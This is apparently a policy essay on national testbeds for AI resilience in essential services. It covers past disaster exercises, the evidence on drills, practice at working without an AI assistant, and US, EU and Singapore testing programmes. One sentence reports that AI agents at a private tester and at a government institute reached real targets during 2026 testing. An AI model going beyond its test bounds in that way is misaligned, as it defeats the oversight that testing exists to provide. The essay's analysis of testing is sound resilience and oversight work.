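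Hurricane Pam's planners projected more than 60,000 deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people. They also expected water to come over the levees, but in Katrina the levees broke. They were right about the kind of help people would need, and rescuers used an idea from the exercise, which was to take people to the nearest high ground first and move them on later. The second step failed, and thousands of people waited at the Superdome stadium for buses. Most were still there three days after the storm.

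A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly implemented the lessons from the Hurricane Pam exercise. A Senate committee found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had postponed a follow-up session because it lacked about $15,000 for travel. Participants had agreed that the evacuation would need many buses, but the plans for providing them were still unfinished in August 2005.

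In October 2016, about 950 people from national and local government, the health service and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, which rehearsed Britain's response to the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic that would kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The organisers' report found Britain's plans and capacity insufficient for such a pandemic. It warned specifically about social care, and Covid-19 later killed tens of thousands of care home residents. The government did not publish the report until October 2020.

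By June 2020, officials had fully acted on only 8 of the report's 22 lessons, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on flu and on coping with deaths rather than preventing the spread. A smaller exercise in 2016, Exercise Alice, had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak, and its participants had discussed quarantine and contact tracing.

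The inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. These deadlines rightly focus on what happens after an exercise, since Pam and Cygnus had both identified the weaknesses well enough. But the repeated findings from CBEST suggest that publication alone isn't sufficient.

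People remember the Pam and Cygnus exercises because similar disasters followed, while the many scenarios that never came true get little attention. The two exercises are therefore not evidence that exercises are good at prediction. An AI exercise does not need an accurate forecast, since much of the recovery is the same whatever the cause.

### Whether exercises improve the response

In a 2017 review of research on health emergency exercises, Skryabina and colleagues found evidence that exercises increase participants' knowledge and confidence and expose gaps in plans, but little evidence that they improve the response to a real emergency. Few studies can test this, because decades may pass before an organisation faces the emergency it rehearsed.

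The same researchers later surveyed health staff who had responded to the 2017 bombing of Manchester Arena. Staff who had taken part in exercises beforehand felt better prepared than those who had not. This evidence is weak because staff judged their own preparedness, and keener staff may have been more likely to volunteer for exercises.

The official inquiry into the bombing was less favourable. In a 2016 exercise in Manchester, the police officer coordinating the first response was overloaded and did not tell the fire and ambulance services that police had declared a terrorist attack. On the night of the bombing a year later, the officer in that role was again overloaded and did not tell them. Individual staff may have gained from rehearsing, but the organisation did not fix a fault it had already seen.

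The best controlled evidence comes from maternity wards, where emergencies are common enough for researchers to count them. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied a Bristol hospital that began training all its staff, with a dummy, to free a baby whose shoulder is stuck during birth. The injury rate in such births fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, although other changes at the hospital over the same years might explain part of the improvement.

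A randomised trial of a related training programme was less encouraging. Lenguerrand and colleagues (2020) introduced the programme at 12 Scottish maternity units in a random order and followed about 87,000 births. In the planned analysis, the odds of a baby being in poor condition five minutes after birth fell by 21%, but the result was also compatible with no effect. There was no improvement when the analysis used the dates units actually started. Two units never ran the training, and its content varied widely among the others.

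Rehearsal may work when an enthusiastic hospital does it well, but a national programme can't assume every site will. Alternatively, the Bristol result may have been partly luck. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. The studies covered a short physical task performed by one team, so they are more relevant to drills in manual switching than to a 370-organisation exercise.

A national testbed could run a trial like the Scottish one. If 40 control rooms agreed to practise running without their AI assistants, the organisers could randomly choose 20 to start this quarter and have the other 20 start the next. Just before the second group started, every control room would get the same surprise session on a simulator. If the rooms that had practised restored power faster, practice would be the likely reason, and the second group would have waited only three months to start. The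 trial would measure performance in a simulator rather than a real blackout, but it would be much better evidence than asking people if they feel prepared.

### Taking the AI away

When the WannaCry ransomware hit the English health service in May 2017, some staff lost the use of their computers and went back to pen and paper. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, so it was not clear at first who should lead the response.

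An exercise that withdraws an AI system would record how long staff take to notice, who decides to start the fallback, how much work staff get through by hand, and how many mistakes they make. In an invented example, a storm produces 260 alarms an hour for 5 hours and then 80 an hour, and each operator can sort 50 an hour without the AI assistant. Keeping up by hand would take six operators for the first 5 hours and two after that.

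| Crew of four | Alarms sorted per hour | Backlog when the storm ends | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four can sort by hand | 200 | 300 | 2.5 hours |
| One has never learned | 150 | 550 | Almost 8 hours |
| All four can, but take 30 minutes to notice the failure | 200 | 400 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| All four have practised recently and sort 65 an hour each | 260 | None | None |

One operator who cannot sort alarms by hand triples the time a crew needs to catch up, because the crew had little spare capacity. At a tabletop exercise, all four crews would have said they would sort the alarms by hand.

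The organisers should pick the crew by lot, since managers tend to send their best people. If 30% of operators can't run the fallback, a random group of four has a 24% chance of including none of them, and a group of ten has a 3% chance. The exercise should also last long enough to include a change of shift. The night crew may have started work after the assistant was introduced, and they will have to take over a half-sorted queue.

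Observers should count only correct work, as they would for a resilience curve. Eurasia Review's *When One Technology Provider Fails, How Many Banks Can Still Pay?* suggests measuring the number and value of legitimate payments that banks complete without weakening their controls. The equivalent for the utility would be the number of alarms its operators rank correctly.

Exercises in working without the assistant can safely begin on a simulator, then move to the live network in calm weather. The assistant can keep running out of the crew's sight, with a supervisor who restores their access if anything goes wrong. The supervisor can then compare the operators' rankings with the assistant's, although a difference doesn't show which was right.

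Most exercises end when the AI assistant is restored, but the crew still has work to do. They have to enter the decisions that operators made by hand during the outage, or the assistant will start with outdated information about the network. They also have to decide when it is reliable enough to use. Organisers can test whether the crew checks the assistant before relying on it by restoring it with a planted fault, such as ranking every alarm from one substation too low.

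## Who runs a national testbed, who takes part and who sees the results

A utility can hold a drill like that on its own, but it can't oblige its AI supplier to join in. It probably won't hear what went wrong in another utility's drill, and it can't easily find out whether the local hospital depends on the same model. A national programme could arrange all of this if the government gave an agency the money and authority, and settled in advance who would see the results.

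### The 2022 proposal

Huang proposed in January 2022 that NIST should test the AI models that federal agencies buy. An agency would submit a description of each model's purpose, designer and training data, and of the people it affected. Researchers, including engineers, lawyers and economists, would then choose tests and write a report card listing the results, the ways the model might malfunction and advice on monitoring it in use.

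Huang opposed a single set of tests for every model because AI has very different uses and effects. Performance can also vary from place to place. For example, AI for detecting a collapsed lung was highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at a second, where the patients were different. With tailored tests, though, an agency choosing between two models might receive report cards that it can't compare.

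The proposal's strength was that the government would be the customer, so it could refuse to buy an untested model. Later American plans instead concentrate on the security of the most advanced models and mostly rely on AI companies to volunteer.

### The bills in Congress

Section 102 of S. 3952, a U.S. Senate bill, would give NIST and the Department of Energy a year to set up a joint testbed programme with the National Science Foundation. National laboratories would work with companies of all sizes to test AI systems, reusing existing facilities where they could. The programme would prioritise security weaknesses, including threats to critical infrastructure and AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks by itself, and some of this work could take place in classified testbeds. Companies that make foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks), AI agents or robots could volunteer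 their models for testing.

Under the bill, officials would judge the programme by how well it encouraged collaboration and how much it affected the use of AI. This would limit the bill's value for resilience, because neither measure would show whether any water company had become more resilient. The programme could score well because dozens of utilities had installed AI assistants, even if their crews were forgetting how to work without them.

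The other limit is confidentiality. Each company decides which of the material it contributes is confidential, and only that company and NIST may see that material. The Department of Energy, which would help run the programme, is not on the list of those with access. Officials may release combined results with the names removed. If the maker of the alarm assistant took part and the testers found a fault, the utilities that use the assistant might learn only that some control-room products have trouble in storms.

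The programme would end seven years after the bill became law. If the agencies took the full year to start it and evaluated it three years later, they would have three years left to use the lessons.

S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to Modern Action, a legislation tracker. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft includes text from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Section 401, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, would create almost the same testbed programme as the Senate bill.

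That section has not gone further. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The bill would require audits of large AI developers, but its *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no testbed. Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

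H.R. 7696 is closer to a resilience testbed. It would give grants to national laboratories and universities to build secure testbeds that simulate cyberattacks on the scale of a whole grid. The American Institute of Physics record *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction on 25 February. The bill had two co-sponsors, both Democrats.

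These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless they become law first. Democrats will then control both chambers. S. 3952 has two sponsors from each party, so a new version is plausible.

### The June 2026 executive order

The White House has acted faster than Congress. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI that gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Participating developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", which can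 include operators of critical infrastructure.

Early access could help a utility find and fix its weaknesses before attackers get the same model. But the government has published no criteria for choosing the partners, so a small water company can't tell whether it would qualify. The government's own tests measure what a model could do to a target, and the order does not call for testing how long the target could keep its service running.

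Officials finished the framework for testing AI models by the August deadline, but the White House would not disclose it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

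The arrangement may also not be entirely voluntary. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes an informal process during the first eight weeks, when the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

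On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to audits and outside evaluation. The president called this approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January.

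| | What it covers | Who does the testing | Is it compulsory? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952, section 102 | AI systems, with security first | NIST, national laboratories and partners | No | In committee when last recorded |
| H.R. 7696 | Simulated attacks on the grid | Laboratories and universities that win grants | No | Introduced, with no later action recorded |
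| FRONTIER Act | Large developers' safety practices | Private auditors | Yes | Under revision |
| June executive order | Models' cyber abilities | Government, led by the NSA | Officially no | In operation, but unpublished |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Company staff and auditors they hire | No | Deadlines set for December and January |

Only H.R. 7696 would build anything like a copy of an essential service, and it covers a single sector.

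### What it would cost

CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, would be an obvious home for a national programme, but Congress has never formally authorised it. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would formally authorise the centre and $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI charge fees to large AI developers and the organisations that audit them.

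The draft's supporters are asking for roughly ten times the amount Congress allowed the centre's predecessor in 2024, which was up to $10 million. The Biden administration had asked for about $48 million extra for the following year, to cover the predecessor and related AI work at NIST. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

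Another problem with S. 3952 is that section 102 does not specify a funding amount. The bill bars NIST from spending the Department of Energy's money and requires it to reimburse the department for the use of its laboratories, unless officials waive the reimbursement. Without a waiver, NIST, a standards agency with a small AI budget, would have to rent testbeds from a department with a much larger one. The laboratories might welcome NIST's business, but they would have little reason to prioritize its work.

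### The European facilities and the Singapore sandbox

In 2023 the EU launched four Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for food and farming, health care, manufacturing, and cities. Each is a network of existing sites in several countries. Together they cost a little over €220 million over five years, or about €11 million a year for each network. The EU pays roughly half.

Their main users are small and medium-sized companies with products nearly ready for sale. A company can try a farm robot in a real field, or diagnostic software in a hospital, at a reduced price. This helps sound products reach customers. But a developer paying for a test has less reason to ask what the hospital would do if the software went offline, because that concerns the hospital more than the product.

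In a 2025 pilot, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. A permanent version, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened that July. The government mainly provides introductions and guidance, which costs much less than building laboratories.

The pilot also produced public lessons. Participants found it hard to decide what to test for their own use, and they rarely had suitable test data. Checking only a system's final answer could miss the step where it went wrong. Language models were useful for grading large numbers of answers, but people had to check the grading. Several companies let the organisers name them in published case studies, probably because these dealt mostly with methods.

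A national testbed could use both approaches, but infrastructure needs the European one more. A matching service can introduce a bank to a tester within weeks, but a tester who has never had access to a substation needs somewhere to practise. Neither programme was designed to measure hours of service lost, so they mainly offer lessons on how to fund a testbed and attract users.

### One national facility or one for each sector

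A single facility would concentrate scarce specialists and would need only one isolated range for dangerous models. Separate facilities would have staff who understood the equipment and already had the operators' trust. Huang's example of the lung software supports separate facilities, since a central laboratory might have approved software that did badly at the next hospital. The precedents also support them, since financial regulators run their own tests and even the National SCADA Test Bed, which served one industry, drew on five laboratories.

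Sharing tests between sectors may save less than one would expect. Suppose, using invented figures, that six sectors all rely on the same four models, and each sector tests ten services a year. Testing a model costs $200,000, and testing one organisation's service costs $500,000. If every sector tests every model, the country pays for 24 model tests and 60 service tests, or $34.8 million. If one laboratory tests the four models for all six sectors, the total falls to $30.8 million, a saving of 11%. Most of the cost comes from testing the services, which nobody can do centrally.

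The better argument for a central body is that sector testbeds could all miss the same danger. Hospitals, utilities and banks might each show that they could cope with losing a supplier, even though all planned to call the same engineers for help. Britain's defence and security simulations revealed shared dependencies of this kind, which the firms had often not noticed.

A reasonable compromise is a small central unit that tests widely used models, keeps a confidential record of who depends on which supplier, and runs a joint exercise every year. Sector bodies would test the services. But regulators might ignore a central unit with no power over them, and S. 3952 would give CAISI no new enforcement powers. The unit would therefore need an agreement that obliged regulators to respond to its findings.

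### Voluntary or required

Companies share more when they choose to take part, and a voluntary programme can start without a new law. Operators and suppliers voluntarily gave the SCADA test bed access to their products. A compulsory test might encourage firms to do the minimum and withhold anything they aren't required to share.

However, the firms with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. In an invented example, 30 out of 100 utilities would exceed their impact tolerance if they lost their AI assistant. If 20% of those 30 volunteer and 60% of the other 70 do, the testbed would test 6 utilities that fail and 42 that pass. The measured failure rate would be 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%.

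Experience in energy and finance favours requiring the most important operators to take part. In energy, voluntary measures after the Aurora test left much of the threat in place. In finance, the EU made attack tests compulsory for selected firms after seven years of leaving the decision to each country. During those years, authorities and testers could learn how to run the tests safely.

An AI testbed could follow the same sequence with a shorter trial, perhaps two years. After that, the largest operators would have to take part, and the government would pay for small ones to participate. A rural water company with four employees can't afford a $500,000 test, and requiring it to pay for one would probably produce paperwork rather than an actual drill.

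Operators also can't force an unwilling supplier to cooperate. Regulators could require operators to put testing rights in new contracts, much as Huang's plan would have relied on the government's purchasing power. A single utility has little influence over a large AI company, but all the utilities in a country would have more if they asked for the same clause.

### Confidential or published results

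Firms are more candid with testers if the results stay private, and a published list of weaknesses would be useful to attackers. CBEST therefore publishes only anonymised findings, whereas American supervisors published each bank's stress test results in 2009. Publishing those was safer because a bank's estimated loan losses are far less useful to an attacker than a map of its network.

Whether to publish or withhold information depends on what kind it is. De Mooy points out that US export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could tell whether a rule applied to them, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests the same approach for frontier models, with a public screen that triggers a review and secret tests used in that review.

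For a resilience testbed, the arrangement might look like this.

| | Operator and its regulator | AI supplier | Other users of the same model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the test works | In full | In full | In full | Everything except attack details |
| Hours of service lost | Exact figures | Exact figures | Figures for the sector | Figures for the sector |
| Fault in the model | At once | At once | At once, with advice on avoiding it | After the repair |
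| Fault in the operator's own network | At once | Only if it has to help | Never in detail | As an anonymised pattern |
| Whether repairs are finished | Exact record | For its own repairs | For the supplier's repairs | Share finished on time |

The column for other users matters most, and S. 3952 would do little for them. If 40 utilities use the same alarm assistant and one finds in testing that it fails in storms, the other 39 should be told. A supplier might object that early warnings would scare away customers, so regulators could give it a short period, say 14 days, to confirm the fault and suggest a workaround before the warning goes out. The warning should go out sooner if the fault could endanger people.

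Removing names will not always protect a supplier. If only three companies sell alarm assistants, the industry will probably guess which one had the fault. A company embarrassed by a summary may not take part again, which is a reason to agree the rules for sharing results before the first test.

### Government staff or private testers

Government testers can see classified information and have no customers to please. But agencies struggle to match private salaries, which is why the House draft would let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal scale. Private testing companies can expand faster. CBEST relies on accredited testing companies but still tests only a few firms a year, so accreditation alone doesn't produce a large supply of testers.

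Private testers usually have a conflict of interest, because the organisation under test chooses and pays them. The original FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license them and would require annual reports to Congress on their independence. The largest developers would need a continuing assessment as well as an annual audit, and an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the government. The earlier House draft also protected licensed auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited. Without that protection, few firms might accept the work, but it also gives auditors less reason to be careful.

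The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding a third group, independent assessors, to the White House's tests. It objects that the NSA's director helps both to set the threshold and to decide which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The assessors would be federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one of MITRE's centres. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers don't fund them, and they already have secure buildings and experienced staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

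This would solve the problem of developers paying their own examiners. It wouldn't make the assessors independent of the government, because the Department of Defense would choose them and many already work for the agencies they would check. The extra step would also take up part of the 30-day review. But this arrangement still seems a better model for a national testbed than either alternative alone, especially for tests that involve dangerous models or replicas of real networks. Accredited companies could do the more routine work.

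The testing companies' work would still need some checking. Suppose a lax company wrongly passes a quarter of the services it approves. If government staff retest five of those services, chosen at random, they have a 76% chance of finding at least one wrong pass. Assigning testing companies at random and paying them from a levy on operators would also help, because a company has less reason to be lenient if its next contract doesn't depend on the operator it is testing.

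AI agents at both a private testing partner and the British government's own institute reached real targets in 2026, which is a reason not to trust either private or government testers too far.

### Objections

AI may change faster than agencies can build tests for it. At the pace AISI measured, the length of task that AI can complete would grow almost sixfold in the year that S. 3952 allows for setting up the programme, which is a serious problem for tests of attackers. The White House got classified benchmarks ready in 60 days, so agencies can move quickly, but outsiders can't judge how good those benchmarks are. Testers could also build the replica once and keep changing the model that attacks it.

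Other tests go out of date slowly. A drill that measures whether a crew can run the grid by hand, for example, doesn't depend on which model has gone offline. A government worried about obsolescence should start with those drills, which need neither a frontier model nor an expensive range.

A pass could also give false comfort, as it did for Allied Irish Banks in 2010. Suppose 30% of services are weak, and a test passes every sound service but catches only 60% of the weak ones. A service that passes still has about a 15% chance of being weak. The result is useful, but a manager who treats the remaining risk as zero and cancels the manual drills may end up worse off than before the test. Testers can reduce this danger by reporting how long the service lasted, under what conditions, and when the result expires. They should also avoid issuing certificates that suppliers could use in advertisements.

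The fear that results will help attackers is reasonable, particularly because a national programme would collect weaknesses from many sectors in one place. Anyone who broke into that database would know more about weaknesses in the country's infrastructure than any single operator does. The central unit therefore shouldn't hold the technical details. Operators could keep them and send only outcomes, affected products and repair dates. But total secrecy can slow the response to a flaw, as it did with Aurora, and AI now makes it easier for attackers to find flaws without stealing a report.

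Regulators already do much of this work in British finance, and a new agency that repeated CBEST would waste the time of the same few specialists. But a financial regulator can't make a power company join its exercise, and a hospital regulator may have no way to test an AI supplier. A national programme should leave existing tests in place and run those that no single regulator can, such as withdrawing the same model from a bank, a hospital and a utility on the same day.
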